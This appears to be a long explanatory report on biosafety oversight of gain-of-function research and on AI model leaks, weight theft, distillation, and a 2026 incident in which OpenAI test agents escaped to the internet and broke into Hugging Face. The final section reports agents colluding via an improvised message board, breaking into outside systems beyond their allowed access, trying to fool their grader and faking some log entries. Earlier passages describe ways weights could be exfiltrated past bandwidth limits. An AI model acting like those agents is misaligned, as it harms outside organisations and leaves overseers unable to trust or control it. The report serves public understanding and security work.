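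The board could only advise, and the main government funders of the research had already taken a side. Wain-Hobson, in *The Fauci factor*, recalls that NIH's director and two other NIH leaders published a newspaper article, "A flu risk worth taking", before either paper came out. He argues that virologists then kept quiet because contradicting their funders was too risky. However, flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause these experiments, and the pause lasted about a year. In March the board reviewed revised versions of both papers, which made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died. It backed full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The only legal obstacle was the Dutch government's demand that Fouchier get an export licence before sending his paper abroad, and he got one.

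The viruses already existed by then, so restricting publication could only limit who read about them. That same month, the United States issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern, which was meant to catch such projects earlier. It issued a companion policy for universities in 2014. The policies applied to certain kinds of experiment and to 15 agents and toxins, which included H5N1 but no coronaviruses.

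### The funding pause and the four reviews

In the summer of 2014, dozens of workers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax that colleagues believed they had killed. That autumn, the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses spread more easily or cause worse illness. NIH also commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, but Wain-Hobson complains that it came only after the controversy had begun and never really weighed the risks against the benefits.

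The pause ended in December 2017 with a new framework, which required a health department panel to review any project expected to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" before the department funded it. GAO found that NIH referred four projects to the panel from 2018 to July 2025. Three went ahead after the researchers changed them or removed parts, and the fourth received no funding.

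Four is a small number compared with the 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that NIH officials told GAO they supported involving the agents and toxins covered by the dual-use policies. Most of that work would not have created a pandemic pathogen, so the difference does not mean that NIH overlooked hundreds of cases. But NIH both funded the research and decided which projects to refer. In 2023 GAO asked the health department to standardise the terms it used to identify projects for referral, but the department had not done so by December 2025.

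A project could avoid federal review without anyone hiding it, as happened at Boston University in 2022. Researchers there combined the spike protein of the omicron variant with the original COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80 per cent of infected mice, fewer than the original virus did but many more than omicron. The university's biosafety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the work, but officials at the NIH institute that supported the team said they learned of the experiment from the press. The university replied that federal money had not directly paid for it, so the university had no duty to tell them.

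A policy issued in May 2024 combined the dual-use and pandemic-pathogen reviews and extended them to more agents. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it and to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime (Executive Order 14292). They missed the order's deadline for a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay.

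NIH had meanwhile suspended projects. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) reports that 40 were on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it was an odd focus if the aim was to prevent pandemics. Critics of the suspension also objected that it had stopped some research on antibodies.

### What the 2026 policy bans and what it leaves to review

NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Earlier policies required extra review for such work. The new one bars federal funding for work that meets both parts of its definition, even if there is only a "substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes. The ban covers work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, rebuilding the 1918 influenza virus, and creating mirror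 life, meaning microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. Some scientists fear that mirror life could threaten much of life on Earth.

The policy requires review of "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which is work that experts would expect to produce one of the outcomes with "non-trivial likelihood". Work in which such an outcome is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. The federal panel checks that the project does not cross into the banned category, and it cannot approve a banned experiment, however large the benefits. Review can be faster in a declared health emergency or for national security, but the benefits must still exceed the risks.

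Federal agencies may not fund life-science research in a "country of concern", or research abroad by institutions or people on the government's lists. Before funding other foreign research that could threaten health or security, agencies must assess the risk and whether the foreign institution's oversight is adequate.

Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether the policy bans the H5N1 experiment. The team is seeking drug resistance, which meets the first part of the definition, and an untreatable strain of bird flu could plainly do serious harm. But the team is trying to find out how a medicine might fail, and the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. The definition of the risk plan that researchers must submit adds to the confusion. Under that definition, the plan is not a way to allow even "potential" research, but the policy's table permits such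 research after review.

This vagueness comes partly from abandoning the old list, which was easy to apply but missed any pathogen that nobody had thought to include. The new definition can cover any biological agent, but applying it takes much more judgement. Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive". His criticism carries more weight than that of someone who opposed regulation from the start.

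The penalties are much clearer. An institution can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, warns that inaccurate certifications could also bring claims under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the federal government. Each year the federal panel may audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work raised no concern. This could be the most useful change in the policy, because an outsider would at last be checking those statements, but the audits are optional.

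The policy is also unfinished. It gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to mid-November 2026, still described those projects as paused and listed no such guidance.

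### How well have the controls worked?

The Select Agent Program has the strongest powers, and its threat to suspend work is credible because it has done so even at important institutions. After Texas A&M University failed to report its 2006 *Brucella* infection, CDC ordered it to stop all work with select agents, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. In July 2019 CDC halted such work at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, after inspectors found problems with waste water treatment and staff who were not following procedures.

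Problems have been harder to discover than to punish. A campaign group, the Sunshine Project, uncovered the Texas infection, not inspectors. Staff at Dugway, an army site in Utah, spent more than a decade sending out live anthrax that they thought they had killed, although the site was registered and subject to inspection throughout. The spores went to nearly 200 laboratories before a private company noticed in 2015.

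The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) gives a mixed account of these controls. Over the past decade it made 58 recommendations on the safety and security of pathogen research, and by December 2025 departments had carried out all but nine. Its 2026 audit found that the health department's procedures broadly matched accepted principles of risk assessment, but that the department told the public too little about the results. Because GAO relied on documents and interviews, its favourable finding is stronger evidence that the reviews are well designed than that they catch dangerous projects. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration told GAO that they had not turned down any pathogen research because of its risks. This could be because they received only safe proposals, fixed problems early or were too lenient, and the audit does not show which.

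Privately funded work remains the largest gap in oversight. A university that takes federal life-science money must now check all its biological research, whoever funds it, and report any dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function projects to its main federal funder every year. This rule would probably have covered the Boston experiment, if the university had judged it to be potentially dangerous. A company without federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, though failing to do so may count against it if it later wants federal money. If the company works with a virus that is not a select agent, it may need no federal approval. GAO has repeatedly called for a single federal body to assess the combined risk from high-containment laboratories, including private work on possible pandemic pathogens, but the government has not created one.

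### Britain's statutory system

In Britain the source of the money matters much less. The Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, must give consent before anyone begins work in the two highest-risk classes of genetic modification. Its inspectors can stop work and prosecute. It doesn't fund the research, so it has no grants programme to protect.

The Pirbright site had the required licences when foot-and-mouth virus escaped in 2007, so licensing alone does not guarantee containment. The agriculture department had issued the licences and was responsible for inspections, but it was also a major customer of the site's research institute. After the outbreak, the Health and Safety Executive took over the inspections. British licensing also deals mainly with containment. Funders and universities are largely left to judge whether the knowledge from an experiment could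 help someone build a weapon, much as they were in the United States.

### Are the rules strict, or do institutions judge themselves?

Virologists who think the rules are strict can point to the number of people who must approve the H5N1 experiment before it begins, the prison sentences for breaking the select-agent law, and the accident record. None of the sources that GAO reviewed identified an illness or outbreak that definitely came from gain-of-function research of concern. Seven of the eight experts it interviewed agreed, while the eighth believed that such research had caused COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt". The record is somewhat reassuring, but few laboratories do this work, so a clean record proves as little here as it did for Fouchier's facility.

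They also worry that stricter rules would hold back useful research. In CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argues that the government should pay for better facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect and treat disease. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told the reporter who interviewed Lipsitch that she thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

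Experts disagree about what the banned experiments achieve, and so about how much a ban would lose. Seven of GAO's eight experts said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but they split evenly on whether it had helped to produce vaccines or treatments for specific viruses. One sceptic noted that a mutation found in a laboratory may never appear in nature. Wain-Hobson adds that the next pandemic after the ferret studies came from a coronavirus, not H5N1. That is fair criticism of anyone who promised to predict the next pandemic, but one pandemic can't show that knowing the mutations is useless for monitoring bird flu.

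Critics of self-regulation have a good case that the people making the decisions have a stake in them. The scientist who wants to do the experiment makes the first assessment, and colleagues at the same university, which stands to receive the grant, make the next. Outsiders can be excluded from the most sensitive stage. UNT Health's *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026), from a university in Texas, forms the dual-use committee from members of the biosafety committee but leaves out the community members. The new federal policy encourages universities to include local people but doesn't require it. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, approves of making the lead scientist responsible. Scientists do know their own experiments best, but they also have the most to lose from reporting honestly that one is dangerous.

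On balance, American rules strictly control how scientists handle listed pathogens but have been much weaker on whether a particular experiment should happen. The 2026 policy tries to correct this with a panel described as independent, but the funding agencies will set it up and it will include government officials. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and it must publish an annual report. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Alina Chan, a biologist who co-wrote a book on the origin of COVID-19, and Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, want to go further and make NIH answer to an independent authority. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a body.

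Only Congress could give such an authority power over private laboratories. Bills introduced in 2025 would create an independent board, but it would have power only over federal funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* lists another option, restricting the riskiest experiments to laboratories that meet set standards for design, operation and maintenance. That would bring the United States closer to licensing. If Congress applied the restriction to everyone, it would also cover companies that never apply for a grant.

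## How do AI models leak or get stolen, and how much harm does a leak do?

American select-agent law works partly by tracking who holds a pathogen. Tracking who holds an AI model is harder because a thief can copy the file. In the cases below, outsiders obtained a model's weights, access to a model that stayed on its developer's computers, confidential designs, or some of a model's abilities, learned from its answers. These leaks differ a lot in how much harm they can do and in whether the developer can stop it.

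### Copies that recipients passed on

The two best-known leaks of weights both began with a copy the developer had shared. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for it and accepted non-commercial terms. The largest had 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. About a week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove their copies, but people were already passing the files directly to one another, and hobbyists soon had the smallest version running on laptops.

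In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older Mistral model. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that might have helped Mistral trace who leaked it but couldn't get the model back.

Both times, the weights leaked without anyone breaking into the developer's systems. The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If 500 people each have a 0.1 per cent chance of passing on their copy in a year, the chance that at least one does so is about 39 per cent. LLaMA leaked after a week, so its recipients were probably less careful than this example assumes.

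### An employee who took designs

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account in 2022 and 2023, while building ties with two Chinese technology companies. The documents described the chips and software that let thousands of processors work together to train large models. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

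Ding took code and designs for an AI supercomputer, but prosecutors did not accuse him of taking a model. Anyone who received the material would still need chips, engineers and months to train a model. But stolen weights go out of date as better models appear, while a good supercomputer design can help train later models too.

Spies may also want to hear what people say at work. According to *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, authorities arrested a Saudi citizen in October 2026 for allegedly bugging an OpenAI conference room in San Francisco that one of the company's executives used.

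### Access through a supplier

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company offered it only to about 40 organisations. A few members of a private online chat group were using it the same day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of how they did it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group then guessed where the model was located, using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had stolen from Mercor, which supplies AI training services.

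The group gained access to Mythos but not its weights, so Anthropic could in principle shut the group out, though it reportedly had not yet done so when the story appeared. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic said it had so far found no breach beyond the supplier's systems. The group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group gave the model simple tasks, such as building websites, to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention.

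David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random chat group had got in, China already had too, though this is a guess. He also said, more convincingly, that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access.

Stolen access to ordinary models has done more visible damage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who broke into companies and stole their API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI model. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and compromised a French retail chain. None of the hacking cases in that report involved Mythos or Anthropic's other top models.

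Suppliers were also the weak point in a break-in that became public in October 2026. Cathedral, a start-up founded by former members of Elon Musk's disbanded Department of Government Efficiency, said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours through flaws in business software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary data and internal messages. According to 24 Chasa, Anthropic replied that Cathedral had first spent days failing to get through Anthropic's own software and had reached only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. Anthropic cut off the access the same day. Neither side mentioned model weights.

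### Training on a model's answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's ability without breaking into any systems. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains another model on the answers. AI developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can do it secretly by posing as ordinary customers and collecting the model's replies.

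In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six China-based companies of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) lists the targets as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, the main models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Restricting a model to fewer customers reduces this risk but does not remove it. The only misuse of its most capable models that Anthropic described in September was distillation.

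Developers are well placed to notice such campaigns because they can see the accounts and the traffic, but they also compete with the companies they accuse. A count of exchanges also does not measure how much a rival gained. At roughly 4,000 characters each, 16 million exchanges is about 64 gigabytes of text. Training on that much text could make a good model much better at writing code or solving problems step by step, but it is not enough to build a model from nothing, so the rival has to supply the rest of the capability.

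### Why nobody can recall a copied model

A developer can send legal notices to websites that host a leaked model, as Meta did, but it cannot remove copies from hard drives it doesn't know about. Anyone who has one of those copies can share the model again.

Some safeguards sit outside the model. Developers filter requests and answers, and they watch for suspicious accounts and ban them. A thief who takes only the weights can run the model without these safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could discover that people were using Claude for worrying biological work partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees.

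The other safeguards are the refusals the model learned in training, which further training can remove. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that once the weights are open the safeguards are "effectively meaningless". CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank report on open-weight models, cites research in which users unintentionally weakened a model's refusals while training it further for a harmless purpose. Standard tests often missed this.

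Hardware limits who can use a stolen model. Just loading a file of about a terabyte takes at least 14 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A company or a well-funded criminal group could rent those, but most hobbyists could not, so a leaked frontier model would not spread to laptops as LLaMA did.

### How long the copying takes

The size of the file also gives a developer one of its better defences. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. A connection of 1 gigabit a second, which many offices have, could carry it out in about 2.3 hours. If the developer limits outbound data to 1 megabit a second, the same transfer takes about 97 days, which gives a security team a much better chance of noticing it. Anthropic announced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025.

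The calculation is a best case for the developer. A thief who accepts some loss of quality can shrink each parameter to half a byte, which cuts the time from 97 days to about 49. The limit also has to apply to all routes combined, since ten routes at 1 megabit per second each would cut the time to under ten days. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the model out on a storage drive.

Serving customers makes it harder to prevent theft by limiting outgoing data. A service that sends a million people 200 characters a second each puts out 1.6 gigabits a second, far above any useful limit. If a thousandth of that traffic were stolen weights disguised as answers, a thief could copy out the whole file in about 61 days. A developer therefore needs tight limits on the machines that store the weights, and a separate, closely checked channel for the answers. Even that would not stop distillation,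 in which a rival uses the answers themselves to train its own model.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for measuring the security of model weights comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should be able to stop. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the scale covers both physical and digital attacks.

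| Level | Attackers it should stop | Roughly what they can put into one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their ordinary work | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
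| 5 | The most capable states, when the target is a top priority | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The biggest practical step is from level 3 to level 4, where the attacker is a government. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. The claim came from two unnamed people and Reuters could not verify it, according to the Reuters version of the story published in Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

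It does fit what Anthropic has claimed. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic adopted stricter protections, called ASL-3, which it said were meant to guard the weights against non-state attackers. It says it has kept improving them since. In *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (2025), Steven Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, praised how much Anthropic had published but complained that it seemed to have loosened its security commitments just in time to meet them. Any company that writes its own standard can loosen it, which is a good reason to prefer RAND's.

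Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully reached level 3, according to Rosen, a researcher formerly at the White House National Security Council who has studied both companies' security. Rosen's assessment appears in World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, a Chinese-language summary of the Financial Times story. Reaching level 4 would be expensive. It would also slow the work of improving models, because it would mean disconnecting systems from outside networks, controlling the supply chain and restricting what staff can access. A company that did this alone would fall behind competitors that didn't.

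Money may not be enough to stop the most capable attackers. learn-anthropic.pages.dev, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's 2026 safety policy, repeats RAND's judgement that robust protection against state attackers is "currently not possible" and will need help from national security agencies. Attackers are also improving. According to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026), AI's growing skill at hacking led to more of the changes in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report than anything else, including changes to weight security and to defences against distillation. RAND's budgets date from 2024, and ten criminals with good AI agents can probably now do work that used to need a larger team.

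### How long a stolen model gives an advantage

The harm from a leak is the harm people do with the leaked model that they would not have done without it. Once anyone can download an equally capable model, someone who wants to misuse one has little need for the stolen copy, so the leak matters mainly until then. Several organisations have tried to measure how long it takes for an equally capable model to become available.

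Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one index of capability, puts the average lag between the best models and the best open-weight ones at about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found a lag of four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. The gap has narrowed since 2024, when an Epoch estimate cited by CFG put it at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, though that estimate used a different method and is only roughly comparable. Adler's example fits the newer figure, since DeepSeek roughly matched OpenAI's o1 model about four months after OpenAI first showed it.

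The record of past leaks is some comfort too. Meta released Llama 2 to the public in July 2023, less than five months after LLaMA leaked, and by April 2024 anyone could download models stronger than Miqu. Nobody has publicly traced a major attack to either leak. But these models were too weak to help much with anything very dangerous, so their record is poor evidence of how much harm a leak of a model like Mythos could do. CFG similarly warns against taking the absence of catastrophic misuse of open-weight models so far as evidence of safety.

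The average also hides differences between skills. Moonshot, one of the companies that Anthropic accused of distillation, acknowledges that its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best American models overall. According to CBS News, the company claims that the model beats some of them at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Conversely, an open-weight model could match a stolen one on general tests but be much worse at the skill that made the stolen model dangerous.

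A thief's lead also depends on when the theft happens. These studies generally measure from a model's public release, but Adler notes that developers often use a model internally for months before that. Suppose a developer holds a model for three months before releasing it, and an equally capable open-weight model appears four months after the release. Someone who steals the weights at the start of those three months has a seven-month lead.

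### Why the first months may be the worst

Harm from a stolen model is not spread evenly over time, which is the strongest reason not to be reassured by a short lag before an open-weight equivalent appears. In cybersecurity, much of the harm could come before defenders have had time to act. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. A thief who had the same model on the day it was ready could have looked for those flaws before any were fixed. An attacker who waited for an open-weight equivalent would have found them already repaired, at least on computers whose owners install updates.

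If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every month, and the harm an attacker can do falls at the same rate, half of all the harm comes in the first month and about 94 per cent within a four-month lag. Real repairs are less regular, and some old systems are never repaired, but a lag of a few months is much less reassuring for software than it sounds.

In biology, by contrast, a leaked model would probably add less to the total harm than the later, lawful release of an open-weight model with the same ability. The leak might give one group a head start, but growing a pathogen takes materials, practice and time. Nobody can make a population immune in a month, so the ability would stay dangerous long after the open-weight release had made it available to everyone.

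The harm also depends on who has the copy. If someone posts the weights publicly, criminals can use them, but defenders can also study them and learn roughly what to expect. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for its investigation because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its work as an attack. If a government steals the weights and keeps quiet, far fewer people can misuse them, but the victim may not know to prepare. A rival state could also build its own model from the stolen one, which would make the theft valuable even after an equivalent open-weight model had appeared.

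All of this assumes that the lag stays short, which depends on a few companies continuing to release the weights of their best models. CFG raised the possibility that the Chinese government could restrict these releases to protect its strategic interests. If open-weight developers keep up partly through distillation, American developers who block it will also lengthen their lead and make the theft of their weights more damaging.

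## What happened when AI systems under test broke into real organisations in 2026?

A model can do damage outside its developer's systems without anyone copying its weights. In the summer of 2026, four AI developers disclosed that agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems. The July break-in at Hugging Face is by far the best documented case, because Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators have all published accounts of it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Another set of breaches happened in tests run by a supplier called Irregular and seem to have had a simpler cause.

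### What OpenAI was testing

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. To pass, an agent has to retrieve hidden text, called a flag, from a target program. Under the instructions, the agent had to use one particular flaw, and any other approach would fail. As is usual in such tests, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

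About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the break-in ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in all, some with large enough budgets to run for days, and each was supposed to work alone.

Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) have not been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so the trouble came mostly from agents that were stuck.

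### Two months of warnings

The agents could fetch software packages from an internal service. On 12 May, one agent left a note there asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Others found such notes and wrote their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet. The same day, agents in another training run used six Hugging Face access codes, which their owners had carelessly left in public, to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed some of the message-board activity and forbidden internet access.

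On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. They saw that agents were using the package service to leave each other messages and to get into other systems. The on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the service, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, withdrew the shared password, blocked the flaw and let the tests resume on 7 July. Agents were on the open internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

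Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several signs. OpenAI largely concedes this, saying that some early signals could have led to a quicker response and that the managers in charge of incident response had not understood what the message board meant. The decision to resume on 7 July looks like the worst of these mistakes. By then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over a shared service. It blocked the method they had used, but then gave similar agents access to a similar service.

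### Five days or a weekend?

Press accounts disagree about how long the attack lasted, mostly because they count from different starting points. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. That is four and a half days, but for roughly the first two the agents were working through other people's systems and looking for a way in. They first obtained confidential information from Hugging Face's production servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a Saturday, so the break-in itself lasted a little under two and a half days. Axios's early report that it happened "over a weekend" was about right for the break-in.

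On 9 July the agents took over a test server that someone had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base outside OpenAI. On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face access codes in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next afternoon another agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. In under 13 hours, agents went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

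Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that together exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 that joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6 per cent ever used the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent took part.

The attack then faded, and nobody has established why. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at once. The investigators think an outside process probably shut them down, since none of the agents had been discussing a common deadline. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, and would have faced many more if the others had not happened to stop.

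### Who noticed

Hugging Face was the first to notice the breach of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to an AI system that searches its security records for unusual patterns. The company closed the holes, replaced the stolen credentials, told law enforcement and went public on 16 July, without knowing whose AI agents had broken in. OpenAI identified them as its own five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

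OpenAI was slower because it was not looking for an attack by its own models. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. Two days later an alarm went off about agents inside OpenAI's own research systems, but it seemed unrelated at first. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of them after its break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

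OpenAI notified Hugging Face one day after its own first alarm, but that alarm came six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack. It also came more than nine weeks after 13 May, when an agent in a training run had used a stranger's Hugging Face access code to look for a file. Such quick notice is not much comfort when discovery comes so late. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but it is much easier to show that a monitor catches an incident when its designers already know what happened.

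### What the agents reached

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They copied four private code repositories and various credentials, including some for the company's internal network and staff messaging. They also made a change in one private repository and proposed merging it under a harmless-sounding label, but nobody did. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. A poisoned model could have spread to thousands of other organisations.

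The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar test. They also read technical records of search queries. In one case an agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one, and in another it encrypted a private archive and uploaded it to a public dataset. OpenAI does not say whether anyone else downloaded the rows or the archive.

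The customer who had rented the server from Modal lost control of it for several days, though Modal says its own platform was not compromised. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. Agents also attacked OpenAI, and by 19 July they had administrator control of part of its research computing. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or on its products.

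The documented harm is stolen credentials, copied data and a lot of emergency work, with no known injury, ransom or loss of service. The agents had little use for most of what they could have taken, and criminals with the same access would have done far more harm.

### What were the agents after?

In July the common explanation was that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. Hugging Face thought so, and Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Dubach points out that Hugging Face later softened its wording. It had first made a claim about an answer key, but then said only that the files appeared to be connected with the tests. OpenAI still said in its August report that the agents hoped to find solutions online.

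Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding clues to how an automated grader worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the grader would check their records to see how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had not set up that check, so any of these agents could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated.

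The figures support this conclusion less decisively than the story does. The investigators had an AI model sort the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts, so most wanted both. It judged the grader to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions for about 30, but the investigators had no time to check these judgements closely. The better argument is that many agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible, and an impossible task has no genuine solution to steal.

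Both versions describe cheating, but they suggest different risks. An agent trying to find an answer has no reason to go on once it has one, but an agent trying to control its own grading has a reason to tamper with the grading system, which usually belongs to the developer. At least 20 per cent of the agents studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent succeeded in faking some entries. The fakes were small trials aimed at the automated grader, and the investigators found very little sign of agents trying to deceive people at OpenAI.

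There are reasons to be cautious about these findings. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although it was one of the two models under investigation. They caught it making errors and often favouring the agents, and could not rule out deliberate deception. They had no access to the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI did not pay them, but it chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details. They write that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The count of agents and the order of events are fairly reliable because they match OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records, but claims about motive deserve less confidence.

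### The breaches in Irregular's tests

Irregular runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. During tests in May, models from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular now calls these breaches a single issue and says it told the developers about it in late July. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but the test systems were connected to the live internet.

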